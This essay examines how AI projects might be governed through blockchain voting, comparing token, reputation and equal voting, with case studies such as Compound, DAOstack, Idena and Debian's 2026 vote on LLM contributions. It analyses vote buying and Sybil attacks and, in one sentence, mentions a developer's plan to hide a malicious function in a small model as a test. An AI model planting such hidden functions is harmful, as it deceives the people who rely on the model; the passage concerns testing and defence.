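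Reports differ on how much of the treasury was at stake. The Block gives 5%, while Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* gives a quarter. The lower figure may be a mix-up, since 499,000 COMP is 5% of all COMP in existence. The Golden Boys agreed to withdraw the proposal in return for a new product that would reward holders for locking their COMP. Compound's members then voted to appoint a guardian with a veto.

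### The study of 28 incidents

Feichtinger and colleagues list 28 incidents up to March 2024, before Proposal 289. A few were not attacks, such as a fault in the voting website Tally that recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour. Fourteen incidents involved control of tokens, four involved bribery, and nine exploited faulty code. Another nine exploited voters' habits or the websites they used, for example by hiding a theft among spam proposals. These counts overlap because eight incidents combined several methods.

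The conference version of *SoK* gives damage figures for 13 of them, totaling about 307 million dollars. Beanstalk accounts for well over half of that.

Pahari and colleagues found ten attacks in the same list that relied on acquiring tokens. Five failed, and they write that in each case a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. This probably overstates the role of vetoes, because Indexed Finance defeated two such attacks in November 2023 without one. The first attacker bought tokens, submitted a proposal, voted and sold the tokens within ten hours, and narrowly lost the vote. Six days later another attacker tried with more tokens. By then the members had begun voting on a proposal to permanently lock their own funds, and the attacker had bought too late to win that vote. Both sides stood to lose everything, so the attacker settled for about 10,000 dollars.

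A failure rate of one half is a poor guide to the odds for a new project. The researchers collected incidents from papers, news, social media and experts, so they would have missed any attempt that nobody reported.

### Votes for hire

People can also get votes without buying tokens. Someone can put up collateral, borrow tokens for a few weeks, vote and return them, so the lender bears the loss if their price falls. Sun allegedly borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's tokens in January 2022 to sway a poll, but returned them unused after others noticed. Paladin rents out only the votes and requires no collateral from renters. Token holders deposit their tokens in its pools and earn fees, though the pools were nearly empty in 2024.

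Bribing voters can be much cheaper than buying tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues cite an argument by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, that small holders give up almost nothing by selling their votes. Suppose a proposal would halve the price of the example project's tokens, so that each user would lose 500 dollars if it passed. If a user's 100 votes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result, selling them has an expected cost of 50 cents, and a one-dollar bribe is worth taking. If all 900 users accept and the proposal passes, together they receive 900 dollars in bribes and lose 450,000 dollars.

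In September 2021, a proposal to hand control of Venus, a lending service, to a new team promised tokens worth 29 million dollars to voters who supported it. It passed, but the developers cancelled it.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, assume that bribes are more expensive, because a briber must pay a voter more than the result is worth to that voter. They still conclude that the risk of large-scale bribery grows as votes become more evenly spread. A briber in the example project can get a majority by approaching eight investors. If every member had the same number of tokens, the briber would have to reach 501 people, which is hardly possible without an automated way to make offers and check that people comply.

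A Dark DAO is a program for buying votes in secret. It pays people only if they vote as directed and hides who has taken part. Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype for buying votes in DAOs on Ethereum. The prototype runs on another blockchain, Oasis Sapphire, whose computers keep data confidential by processing it in a sealed part of the chip. The buyer and sellers can rely on the program without trusting each other, while everyone else sees ordinary votes. The researchers also built a version that is easier to use but hides less.

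They think Dark DAOs are not yet a threat because voting power in today's DAOs is so concentrated. In 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no Dark DAO in operation, although a successful one would leave little evidence.

Secret ballots make vote buying harder by preventing buyers from checking how sellers voted, but they are only a partial solution. Snapshot's "shielded voting" hides votes until the count, which makes last-minute manoeuvres harder, but then reveals every vote, so a buyer can wait to pay until then. A system called MACI keeps votes encrypted, but a coordinator can decrypt each one and might pass the information on. Manzano Kharman and Smyth add that voters who create their own secret keys can sell them, allowing the buyer to cast the votes directly. Where members delegate their votes, secrecy also prevents them from checking how their delegate voted, and it doesn't stop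 anyone from buying tokens openly.

### Five defences and what they cost

Counting the tokens each account held at an earlier date stops attackers from voting with flash loans. Even a delay of one block would have stopped the attack on Beanstalk, but not the Compound buyers, who had started months ahead. If the count uses balances from before a proposal becomes public, only the proposer knows when to buy, a flaw that auditors found in a voting system called Snapshot X in 2023. A later date lets both sides buy. With either date, a holder who sells afterward keeps the votes without the financial risk.

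A timelock helps only if someone cancels the proposal, or members take their money out, before the delay ends. It also delays urgent repairs. Pahari and colleagues' sample includes 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain. Nine of these have no timelock, and the other 15 have delays of one to three days.

If tokens must stay locked after a vote, an attacker also loses money when the attack lowers their price. Suppose the buyer of 188,001 tokens has to hold them for a year while the price falls from 10 dollars to 2. The loss is 1.5 million dollars, which would deter someone hoping to steal 1 million but not someone after a model that cost 20 million. Locking also cuts members off from their money and tends to concentrate votes in intermediaries, as it did at Curve. If few members are willing to lock their tokens, an attacker has fewer votes to beat, which can make an attack cheaper.

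A guardian with a veto can stop a bad proposal after every other safeguard has failed, but only if the guardian is paying attention. Yuan Finance had a guardian in 2021, but an attacker with 4% of the tokens still got a proposal through. A guardian can also cancel good proposals. When the developers at Venus blocked a bribed majority, they showed that they could block any majority. Without a guardian, members have to defeat every attack by voting. Pahari and colleagues list seven DAOs, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, where votes are easy to buy, nothing protects against last-minute voting and no independent party has a veto. In some of these DAOs the proposer can cancel a proposal, but an attacker would have no reason to cancel their own.

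Some DAOs let a dissatisfied minority leave with its share of the treasury, so that a hostile majority can take only its own share. In 2023, a large group of Nouns members left with about 27 million dollars this way. The procedure is slow, so it works only against attacks that members expect. The option to leave can also attract people who want to break up the project. At Yam Finance, a token that sold for 11 cents would have brought 25 cents from the treasury, and holders voted for the payout.

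This defence suits money because money is divisible. For example, a user who leaves could take 100/940,000 of the treasury's cash, but the same fraction of a model's weights would be useless. The project could give each departing user a full copy of the weights, but then anyone with a single token could get the whole model by quitting.

### Recovering money and recovering weights

A stolen treasury can sometimes be recovered. Anyone can trace the coins from account to account on the blockchain, and the people who run it can sometimes freeze a holding, as Steem's witnesses did, or rewrite the record, as most of those running Ethereum did after the attack on The DAO. Thieves may also bargain, and the attacker who drained Mango Markets in October 2022 returned part of the money after a vote by its members. A thief who has spent the original coins can still make up the loss with other money.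 Beanstalk's money, however, disappeared into a mixing service.

None of this works once an attacker has copied the model weights. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the project might not notice the theft, and no shared record shows how many copies exist. An attacker who returns the weights can keep a duplicate, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Even if the project reversed the vote and took back control, and the attacker's tokens became worthless, the attacker would still have a working model. Guardians and timelocks therefore protect the weights only if nobody can copy them until the delay has run out.

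## Voting by reputation

Under reputation voting, members earn points by contributing to a project, and each member's voting weight is their share of all the points. Members cannot transfer their points, so outsiders cannot buy enough of them to gain a majority.

Software projects were giving people votes for their work before blockchains existed. The Apache Software Foundation, founded in 1999, looks after hundreds of free programs, many written by volunteers. Each project has a committee whose members have one binding vote each. The committee adds newcomers when it thinks their work has earned them a place. A company cannot buy a place, but it can pay an employee to do enough work to earn one.

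### What counts as work, and who scores it

Colony is a platform for running organisations on a blockchain. According to its documentation page *Reputation*, members earn points mostly by receiving payments in the organisation's own token. Buying tokens on an exchange earns no points, so the Compound buyers' method would not work by itself. But whoever approves payments also decides who gets votes. A programmer who asks to be paid in a stable currency earns no points for that work, even if a colleague earns them by doing the same job for tokens.

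In Colony's original design, an evaluator also gave finished work one, two or three marks. The worker gained points equal to the payment for two marks and one and a half times as many for three, but lost points equal to the payment for one. The worker graded the manager too, and both submitted their grades in secret so that neither could retaliate.

Other systems replace the evaluator with a calculation. SourceCred reads a project's activity on discussion forums and on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Much as in Google's original ranking of web pages, a contribution scores well if other well-scored people and contributions point to it. MakerDAO tried SourceCred in 2020 to pay people for useful forum posts. *MeritRank* (2022) describes a similar calculation for DAOs, based on members' feedback on one another. It is meant to tolerate fake accounts by limiting what they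 can gain. Such calculations avoid arguments about individual scores, but they count only work that leaves a record.

Members of Backfeed, an early platform, earned reputation by voting early for the option that later won, according to *Uncentralisable Ledgers and their Impact on Voting Systems* (2018). This rewards people for guessing how others will vote. A safety tester who spots a flaw that everyone else has missed would earn more reputation by keeping quiet and voting yes.

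### Points that fade

If points never fade, founders have a lead that newcomers can hardly make up. A common remedy is to remove a fixed fraction *d* of everyone's points each month. If a member has *R* points now, next month's total is

$$R_{\text{next}} = (1 - d)R + \text{points earned}$$

A member who earns 10 points a month and loses 5% of their balance each month levels off at 200 points, because 5% of 200 is 10. If the member leaves, half the points are gone after about 13.5 months. The table compares this rule with no decay and with the 90-day half-life in Colony's original design. The last column assumes that both members earn 10 points a month and one started five years before the other.

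| Monthly decay | Level reached with 10 points a month | Half-life | Newcomer's points after a year, as a share of the older member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | None | 17% |
| 5% | 200 | 13.5 months | 47% |
| 20.6% | 48 | 3 months | 94% |

Fast decay keeps votes with the people doing the work now, but it penalizes anyone who takes a break. With a half-life of three months, a member who takes six months of parental leave comes back with a quarter of their points. Colony's current documentation gives a half-life of 600,000 blocks, or about 3.5 months, so the actual period depends on how fast the blockchain produces blocks.

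Decay also has no effect on voting shares unless someone is still earning points. When everyone stops work, all points shrink at the same rate and the shares stay the same. An inactive project therefore stays under the control of whoever was active last, and one person who resumes work can gain votes quickly.

Apache holds that merit does not expire, and people who return after years away can usually take up their old role. This carries limited risk because long service never brings anyone more than one vote. Members of the Polkadot Fellowship, a body of programmers who maintain the Polkadot blockchain, hold ranks and must periodically show evidence of recent work or drop a rank. A member at the lowest rank entitled to vote on a question has one vote, and members at the next ranks up have 3, 6 and 10.

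### Points for one field or for everything

Colony divides an organisation into teams and gives each member a separate reputation score in each team. Someone who earns 10 points in the backend team also gets 10 points in the development team above it and in the organisation as a whole, but none in the frontend team. An AI project could use the same arrangement to let its safety testers decide which tests to run.

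The electorate can then become very small. The first person to earn points in a new field would decide everything in it until somebody else earned some. To avoid this, Colony uses the parent team's scores while a new team has less than a tenth of its parent's points. An AI project with three safety testers would still have to decide whether those three should be able to block a release on their own.

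When reputation is scored separately for each field, someone has to decide which field a question belongs to, and that choice may settle the result. The release of a model, for example, could be treated as a question for the safety team, the sales team or everyone. In an earlier version of Colony's procedure, a member who objected to a decision also specified whose reputation would count in the vote.

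### How members lose points

Members of a Colony organisation can lose reputation points in disputes as well as through decay. One member puts up tokens in support of a motion, and a member who disagrees puts up tokens against it. If both sides raise the full amount, the team votes. Colony's *Objecting and Creating a Dispute* describes secret votes, weighted by reputation in that team. Voters share a reward from the losing side's tokens whichever way they voted, so, unlike at Backfeed, nobody gains by voting as others do. Members still need some tokens to take part, so Colony does not exclude money completely.

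In Colony, accounts with the arbitration permission can deduct points directly but cannot award them. The designers expected most organisations to give this permission to a program that acts only after a vote. If a person holds it instead, they can take away an opponent's votes just before a decision, so an auditor should then treat the permission like an admin key.

### The vote before the vote

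Suppose the example project gives each contributor 100 points, each user 1 and the investors none. The contributors then hold 9,000 of the 9,900 points, or 90.9% of the votes, and fifty of them are enough for a majority. The 900 users share the other 9.1%. The investors have no votes, compared with 66.5% under token voting.

Now suppose the project also gives points for reporting faults, which raises each user's score from 1 to 11. The users then have 9,900 of 18,900 points, a majority of 52.4%, although nobody has changed their opinion or done different work. For many decisions, the scoring rule therefore determines the outcome before anyone votes.

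The members who vote on the scoring rule are those whom the current rule favours. Here the contributors would have to agree to give up their majority. Setting the initial scores is also a problem, because a new organisation has no record of work to base them on. Colony lets the founder assign points at the start, assuming that decay will make them unimportant later.

### Soulbound tokens

Reputation normally counts only in the project that awarded it. In *Decentralized Society* (2022), Glen Weyl, Puja Ohlhaver and Vitalik Buterin proposed "soulbound" tokens, which people could use across projects. Universities, employers and clubs would issue these tokens to a person's account to certify a degree, a job or a membership, and the owner could not sell them. A new account would have no history, so a Sybil attack would take more effort.

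The proposal would also use these tokens to adjust voting weight. People who share many affiliations probably have similar interests and information, so their votes would count for less when they agree. Ten employees of one chip supplier would have less influence together than ten members with no shared affiliations.

Critics objected to a permanent public record of people's jobs and memberships. The proposal concedes that governments or lenders could use such records to discriminate against groups they dislike. Specialists in digital identity pointed out that people can already hold signed certificates privately and show them only when necessary. Supporters reply that cryptography can prove a fact about a token without revealing the rest. This works well for a single fact, such as whether someone has a degree, but it is much harder to discount the votes of people with shared affiliations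 when those affiliations are secret.

### What became of the platforms

The fullest record of reputation voting comes from DAOstack, a platform that raised 30 million dollars in 66 seconds in 2018. Its points, called REP, were not transferable. Davó et al. (2025), in *The rise and fall of DAOstack*, analysed all 92 DAOs on the platform and interviewed six of its core users. Half of the DAOs had three members or fewer, and only 26 deployments showed much activity. These are some of the larger ones:

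| DAO | Members | Members needed for a majority | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXdao (on Ethereum) | 489 | 16 | 0.90 |
| Genesis Alpha | 268 | 62 | 0.38 |
| necDAO | 140 | 5 | 0.89 |
| PrimeDAO | 95 | 18 | 0.47 |

DXdao, the most active, needed 16 members for a majority, the same as the number of delegates Messias and Ide counted at Uniswap. Its non-transferable points had not made it noticeably more equal than a large token-voting DAO.

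The way DXdao first distributed voting rights is a likely reason. DXdao took over an exchange called DutchX and, according to DutchX's documentation, distributed its first voting rights in a "vote staking period" from 29 May to 28 June 2019. People received voting points for locking tokens, so the initial distribution depended on money. Afterwards nobody could sell their points, and members who lost interest usually kept them.

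Davó et al. describe DAOstack's organisations as drifting towards oligarchy, as Wikipedia and other volunteer projects have. Their table gives only one distribution for each DAO, so it cannot show whether power became concentrated over time or was concentrated from the start. Genesis Alpha and PrimeDAO suggest that a fairly large group can avoid such concentration, at least for a year or so.

About 65% of members never voted, and the average proposal drew votes from 8% of members. At DXdao, average turnout was 0.8%, or fewer than five of the 575 members across its two blockchains.

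DAOstack had expected low turnout, and its *Holographic Consensus* describes a trade-off between making decisions quickly and representing members accurately. The platform normally required support from more than half of all points, but it required only a simple majority of votes cast if enough people bet on a proposal's success. They bet with GEN, a token that anyone could buy, unlike the points. Of the proposals that qualified for the easier vote, 97% passed. The designers had hoped for independent forecasters, but members backing their own DAO's proposals placed 83% of the bets, and nearly a third of proposals had bets from the people who wrote them. Wealthier members could therefore pay to make a proposal easier to pass.

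DAOstack's developers stopped supporting its applications in early 2021, and DXdao voted to leave the platform in April 2023. Ethereum's high fees and free competitors such as Snapshot were major reasons for this, so DAOstack's collapse is weak evidence against reputation voting itself.

DXdao's own members saw a different problem. DXdao had sold a tradable token, DXD, to pay for product development, so the people with money in the project and the people with votes were separate groups. *Solution Requirements*, an undated set of redesign notes, says that holders of reputation "have no incentive for good governance" and suggests requiring both DXD and reputation to vote. This repeats the argument from financial stake, and it would have reintroduced money as a second condition for voting.

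Colony seems to have survived mainly as a tool for managing a team's money, so Davó et al. are too harsh in counting it among the platforms that have died. It moved to another blockchain, Arbitrum One, and closed its old app at the end of 2024. It also stopped calculating reputation on the old blockchain before the public version of that process was available on the new one. Its later announcements are about staged payments and an easier interface.

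Apache and the Polkadot Fellowship have lasted better, perhaps because they rely less on reputation. Apache's committees decide about software, and anyone who disagrees can copy the code and develop it elsewhere. The Fellowship can put urgent technical proposals on a faster track, but Polkadot's token holders still have the final vote.

### How much influence contributors already have

People who build a project may have a lot of power even under token voting. Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this power in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. They collected votes cast on Snapshot from November 2020 to December 2022 and removed inactive or immature DAOs, which left 872 DAOs, 35,124 proposals and nearly a million voters. They counted an account as a contributor if it owned a DAO's registered name, administered its voting page or had created its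 smart contracts.

In the median DAO, contributors cast 4.26% of the votes. Their average share was more than 10% in 297 DAOs and more than half in 66, and they were the only voters in nine. These figures include people who contributed to one DAO and voted in another.

The researchers also looked for proposals that a DAO's own contributors had decided. They found 2,100, or 6% of proposals, across 178 DAOs. A proposal counted if the contributors outweighed both the other voters on the winning side and everyone who chose the runner-up. That test is somewhat loose, because the same option might have won without the contributors. But the study missed contributors who wrote code on GitHub and did not put it on the blockchain themselves, so it probably understates their number.

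To study trading before votes, the researchers recalculated the results of 8,116 proposals using each voter's token holdings on each of the previous 100 days. The winner changed at least once in 1,202 cases, and changes became more frequent as the vote approached. This is consistent with people buying tokens to win, but doesn't prove that they did. Reputation voting would prevent such purchases.

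Reputation voting would not prevent insiders from using what they know. Balietti and colleagues cite a finding by Cong and colleagues that people managing DAO proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on inside information. Most of the 872 DAOs weighted votes by tokens, so none of this tests reputation voting directly, but it does give an idea of how large the change would be. In a typical DAO, contributors' share of the votes would rise from about 4% to nearly all.

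### Friendly grades, busywork and rented accounts

Contributors who grade each other's work can gain voting power by giving each other high marks, and no single grade would look suspicious. Suppose 46 of the 90 contributors in the example project form a group. With 100 points each, they have 46.5% of the votes. If they give each other Colony's top mark while everyone else gets the middle one, their scores rise to 150 and their share to 56.6%.

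A project can publish the grades, assign evaluators at random and let members appeal. These measures help with routine work but less with specialised work, where the only people able to judge a new training method may be the few who developed it.

Members may also choose work for its points. If every accepted code change earns the same number of points, a programmer can earn ten times as many by splitting one change into ten. Graders can refuse to reward this, and a project can hold back some points until it knows whether the work was good. Rewarding people for preventing problems is harder. A tester who spends a month showing that a model isn't ready for release may produce only a two-page report, while the colleagues who built the model have hundreds of accepted changes.

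People can still hand over a whole account even if its points are non-transferable. An owner can rent out the secret key for a week, and points decay far too slowly for that to matter in so short a time. Colony also awards points to accounts run by smart contracts, and whoever controls such a contract could sell that control along with the points. The proposal for soulbound tokens includes a way for a person's communities to restore access to a lost account. This would make buyers nervous, because the seller could reclaim the account, but it doesn't protect against short rentals. Groups whose members know each other, such as an Apache committee, are more likely to notice when somebody else is using a colleague's account.

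### People who are affected but do not contribute

Defenders of reputation voting argue that contributors understand the project and will have to live with its problems. That makes sense for choosing a programming language, but when the decision is about whom an AI system may harm, reputation voting excludes most of the people affected. Someone whose photographs are in the training data, or who loses money to a fraud committed with the model, has no reputation points and therefore no vote.

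Contributors also have their own interests. If their wages depend on an early release, the 90 contributors in the example project might approve it for much the same reason the investors would. The contributors could be better informed than the investors, but they would not necessarily be more careful about harm to outsiders.

A project could give reputation points for using the model, supplying data or reporting harm. The users' scores in the example show how quickly this can change who is in control, and rewarding reports of harm gives people a reason to invent them. It might be better to use reputation only for technical questions and let a wider group decide the rest. The division between technical and other questions would then need as much protection as the scores.

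### When AI agents write the code

Points for work are supposed to be harder to buy than tokens because work takes a person's time. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, can earn points with less of that time. Colony's accounts do not show whether a person or a program earned the points. *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (2026) explicitly allows a participant to be "human or artificial", with power that depends on ratings from other participants.

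Suppose each of the 90 contributors earns 10 points a month for one accepted piece of work and has levelled off at 200 points, for a combined total of 18,000. An investor rents agents that complete 180 such pieces a month, at 50 dollars each. After 14 months the investor has spent 126,000 dollars and has about 18,400 points, more than all the contributors together. A bare majority of the tokens would have cost 4.7 million dollars. The agents may have done useful work, but the investor gained the votes by paying for that work.

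The reviewers could refuse some of the work, and they might not be able to check 180 submissions a month anyway. The project could then award points for reviewing instead of writing, on the grounds that human judgement is now scarcer than code. But agents can review code too, and a reviewer who approves whatever an agent recommends would earn as many points as one who reads every line. Awarding points for taking responsibility might work better. A named person would answer for each change, whoever or whatever wrote it, and lose points if it caused damage.

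Limiting how many votes anyone can earn would do more to contain the problem. On an Apache committee, a person with a thousand agents still has one vote. The limit only works if the project can tell whether two accounts belong to different people, which requires proof of personhood or members who know each other. Without that check, someone who splits the same work between ten accounts could get ten times as many votes, whereas under Colony's rule they would get no extra votes.

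## One person, one vote

Under an equal vote, every member of a project with *n* members has a voting weight of 1/*n*, regardless of what they own or how much work they have done. In the example project, each member has 0.1% of the vote, so any 501 members can pass a proposal.

### The case for counting people

The main argument for equal votes is that people who have to live with a decision should have an equal say in it. A user whose letters are in the training data could lose far more from a careless release than their 100 tokens are worth. Lina Srivastava, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, wants the communities that directly experience AI's harms to help govern it, and recommends investing in cooperatives for this purpose. Balietti and colleagues make the more practical argument that when few of the people concerned take part, decision-makers have less information and are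 more prone to groupthink.

Equal votes are also not sold on any exchange. At 20% turnout, an outsider could take over the example project under token voting by buying about $1.9 million worth of tokens, but under an equal vote the same tokens would give the outsider at most one vote.

Members can still rent out their votes, and the price may be very low. If 200 of the 1,000 members vote, a buyer needs 201 of the other members' accounts to outvote them. At 100 dollars each, this costs 20,100 dollars, about 1% of the price of the tokens. The buyer's main difficulty is finding 201 willing members before one of them warns the others.

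Inventing 201 members would be even cheaper. An equal vote therefore needs proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a human being who has no other account in the system. The computer scientist Bryan Ford has worked on this problem since 2008. In his July talk *Democratic Voting in DAOs*, Ford (2026) described influence based on wealth as a largely solved problem, technically, and influence based on persons as largely unsolved.

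### Five ways to tell members apart

| Method | What it shows | Who may be left out | What members reveal | How one person can still control many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership roll | An organisation has admitted this person | Anyone the gatekeepers turn away | Their name or record, to the organisation | Controlling admissions, or paying members |
| State identity document | A government has issued papers to a named person | People without papers | Usually their legal name and date of birth | Paying the holders of real documents |
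| Biometrics | This body has not enrolled before | People far from a scanner, or whose scan fails | A bodily feature they cannot change | Buying the logins of people who have enrolled |
| Vouching | Existing members know this person | Newcomers without contacts | Who knows whom | Vouching for people who don't exist |
| Simultaneous meetings or tests | This person was in one place, or at one screen, at a set time | People who cannot attend | Their presence, and at a meeting their face | Paying people to attend |

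The five methods overlap in practice. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, combines a membership roll with vouching and sometimes state documents. According to the Debian Wiki, applicants need a cryptographic key that at least two existing members have signed. The key should be linkable to a real-world identity, although Debian accepts pseudonyms in some circumstances. If no member lives within reach, Debian can accept a scan of a passport or driving licence, signed with the applicant's key.

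Two signatures would be weak protection on their own. Suppose a project admits anyone with two vouchers and lets each member vouch for ten people. Two dishonest members could then admit ten fake members, who could admit fifty more. Debian also expects applicants to show that they can do useful work, which probably protects it better than the signatures do. Inventing a hundred Debian developers would have meant doing the work of a hundred people, though AI agents make this easier.

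The people who control the membership list have power over every vote. Under the constitution ratified by Debian (2022), delegates appointed by the elected leader may refuse new developers or expel existing ones. The leader cannot make these decisions directly, and the developers can overrule the delegates by a vote. This is a reasonable safeguard for members, but anyone the delegates have turned away cannot vote on whether to overrule them.

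A project that relies on government identity documents doesn't have to vet people itself. The documents are weaker proof that nobody has joined twice, because some people hold two passports. Goldfinch's low registration suggests that requiring them also deters people from registering. Software can now read a passport's chip and prove that the passport is valid and hasn't been used to register before, without revealing the holder's name. This reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't help people who have no passport.

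World, which launched as Worldcoin in 2023, photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they have not enrolled before. As membership grows, the system becomes more likely to refuse a newcomer by mistake. If the scans of two different people match by mistake with probability *f*, and *N* people have already enrolled, the probability of a wrongful refusal is about *N* × *f*. With a hypothetical *f* of one in a billion, that is one in a million at 1,000 members and 1% at 10 million. The opposite error, failing to recognise someone who has already enrolled, would let that person vote twice.

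Iris scans carry a high privacy risk because people cannot replace their irises if the data leaks. Authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting scans in 2024. A scan at enrolment also does not show who is using the account a month later.

### Meetings, tests and rented people

Ford's own proposal, from 2008, relies on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. People gather in an enclosed area, the organisers shut the doors at a fixed time, and everyone gets one token on the way out. Groups in many cities can do this at the same time, so nobody can attend two events. No one has to give their name. Encointer, a project in Zurich, uses regular meetings of this kind to confirm that its participants are real and to issue a local digital currency. The method excludes people who are ill, at work or far from a meeting, and participants have to keep coming back.

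Idena moved the meeting online, where its members all logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. Members earned a small income in Idena's own coin. *Compressed to 0*, a study of the network from 2019 to 2022 that Ford draws on, found that the puzzles seemed to keep automated accounts out. That finding is too old to show that the puzzles would stop today's AI models.

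Voting equality failed on Idena because operators of "pools" paid real people to take the tests and then ran their accounts. The operators had economies of scale and knew much more about the network than the people they paid, and their pools came to dominate the network. A check on personhood alone would not have detected the problem, since each account could pass as a separate person.

Ford proposes countering coercion and vote buying by giving people fake credentials as well as a real one. Both kinds appear to work, but only votes cast with the real one count. Someone under pressure can hand over a fake, and a buyer can't tell whether a purchased credential is real. In TRIP, a system Ford presented, voters go alone into a booth where a kiosk prints their credentials on paper. The order in which it prints three codes determines whether a credential is real. The voter sees the order but cannot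 prove it to anyone afterwards.

In a user study, 96% of participants understood what the fake credentials were for and 76% made at least one, but only 53% said they would do so in real life. Of the participants, 26% had experienced voter coercion or knew somebody who had. The system had a usability score of 83%, compared with 60% for Helios, an online voting system without this protection.

These results are encouraging for a project that can set up supervised booths. The system would help less on a network like Idena if the same credential also earned an income, because a buyer could identify the real credential by waiting to see which one received payments. Separating votes from income would prevent this. A project that lets people join entirely online cannot offer a booth, and Ford considers it a mistake to rely on cryptography alone.

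### Quadratic voting

An equal vote gives the same weight to a member who barely cares about a decision and one whose job depends on it. Quadratic voting tries to take account of how much people care. Each member gets a budget of credits to spend across several issues, and casting *n* votes on one issue costs

$$c(n) = n^2$$

One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. Each additional vote takes more credits than the one before, so members have a reason to spread their credits and to save them for the issues that matter most to them.

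The economist Glen Weyl, one of the three people who proposed soulbound tokens, developed the argument that this is efficient. Suppose a member would gain *v* if a proposal passed, and one more vote has a small probability *p* of changing the result. Another vote is then worth *pv* to the member. Its cost is roughly 2*n*, the rate at which *n*² grows. The member keeps adding votes until the two are equal, so

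$$n = \frac{pv}{2}$$

If *p* is the same for everyone, each member buys votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, and the side with more at stake in total wins. This result depends on the price being the square of the number of votes bought. If every vote cost 1 credit, a member who valued another vote at more than that would keep buying, and the people with the strongest feelings or the most credits would dominate the vote.

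Suppose a proposal in the example project would bring each of the 900 users 20 dollars and cost each of the 90 contributors 1,000 dollars. The users would gain 18,000 dollars in total, and the contributors would lose 90,000. If members voted for their own interests, an equal vote would pass the proposal by 900 to 90. If votes were proportional to what each member stood to gain or lose, it would fail by five to one.

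The argument depends on conditions that real votes meet only roughly. Members have to make similar guesses about the chance that a vote will change the result. If credits are sold for money, a rich member can buy votes on issues they care little about, so the gain in dollars no longer shows how much people care. Giving every member the same number of credits avoids this but limits how strongly anyone can object. With 100 credits each, the 90 contributors could cast at most 900 votes, the same number the 900 users could cast by spending one credit each. Friends can also cheat by trading favours. One member needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but two members who cast five each need only 50 in total.

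Inclusive.AI, an experiment in public voting on AI, used quadratic voting alongside other methods. Some DAOs use a simpler variant without credits, in which each member's votes equal the square root of their tokens. Under this rule, an investor in the example project has 250 votes, a contributor 50 and a user 10.

| Rule | Investors | Contributors | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token voting | 66.5% | 23.9% | 9.6% |
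| Square root of tokens | 15.6% | 28.1% | 56.3% |
| Square root, after one investor splits their tokens over 625 accounts | 38.6% | 20.5% | 40.9% |
| Equal vote | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The third row shows why this rule fails without proof of personhood. Someone who divides *t* tokens equally among *m* accounts has

$$m\sqrt{\frac{t}{m}} = \sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{t}$$

votes, so the split multiplies their votes by the square root of *m*. One investor who spreads 62,500 tokens over 625 accounts has 6,250 votes instead of 250, and their share rises from 1.6% to 28.4%. Under token voting the same trick would gain nothing.

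Proof of personhood would stop the investor from creating fake accounts but not from recruiting real people. If the investor gave 625 tokens each to 100 employees who voted as instructed, the group would have 2,500 votes, or 13.7%. Quadratic voting therefore has the same weakness as Idena, and a purchased member is worth more to the buyer than under token voting.

### Debian's votes on AI

Two questions about AI have been proposed for an equal vote in Debian, but only one reached the ballot. The first proposal, made by the developer Mo Zhou in April 2025, concerned AI models released under a free licence without their training data or the program that trained them. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), such models would not have met the project's guidelines for free software and could not have gone into "main", the central section of its software archive. Eight other developers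 sponsored the proposal.

Zhou withdrew Proposal A in May in a message to members, *withdrawing Proposal A* (Debian, 2025). Zhou described the community as "underprepared" to vote, because people with other views had too little time to write alternatives and nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Zhou also planned to hide a malicious function in a small model and ask how others would repair it using only its weights. In *Withdrawing my option*, another developer, Hartman (2025), withdrew a rival proposal that had too few sponsors, to avoid a vote the project was not ready for. Debian lists the resolution as withdrawn.

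The second question was whether developers could use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text and code, in their work for Debian. Lucas circulated a draft in February and disclosed that an AI tool had suggested one of its clauses (*General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). Formal discussion ran for three weeks from 23 July, and voting lasted two weeks in August.

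Debian lets members rank the options instead of choosing one. Any developer can add an option with the support of five others, and "None of the above" is always on the ballot. An option drops out unless enough voters prefer it to "None of the above". Most options need a simple majority for this, but a change to a founding document needs three to one. The secretary then compares the remaining options in pairs, and an option that beats each of the others head to head wins. This is called the Condorcet method. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the results for all eight proposals:

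| Option | Against "None of the above" | Winning option's result against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban LLM contributions in the Social Contract | 144–257 | 287–115 |
| 2. Allow them with conditions, including disclosure | 267–139 | 203–148 |
| 3. Reject LLMs as far as practical | 176–230 | 272–127 |
| 4. Accept them in Debian's own work, marked as AI-assisted | 259–146 | 232–115 |
| 5. Responsible use, with disclosure encouraged (winner) | 281–126 | none |
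| 6. Discourage LLMs but leave the choice to contributors | 276–133 | 210–130 |
| 7. Disallow AI output in direct contributions | 213–192 | 251–139 |
| 8. Discourage LLMs because of climate damage | 225–176 | 244–154 |

A yes-or-no vote could have produced the opposite result. Voters preferred option 7, which would have kept AI output out of direct contributions, to "None of the above" by 213 to 192, so it would have passed if it had been the only proposal and people had voted in line with their rankings. It lost clearly on the actual ballot, which also included the permissive options. A person who controls the ballot can therefore have a lot of power even when all votes are equal, so Debian's low bar for adding options seems as important as its equal votes.

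Debian (2026) counted 425 votes from 1,045 developers, a turnout of 40.7%. Nobody outside the count can see how a named developer voted, but members can check that the published list includes their vote. In *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM*, the developer Hertzog (2026) found the choice difficult and was glad the vote was secret. Members who can find their own vote in the list can presumably also show it to a buyer, so Debian's system makes the count easy to check but somewhat weakens protection against vote buying.

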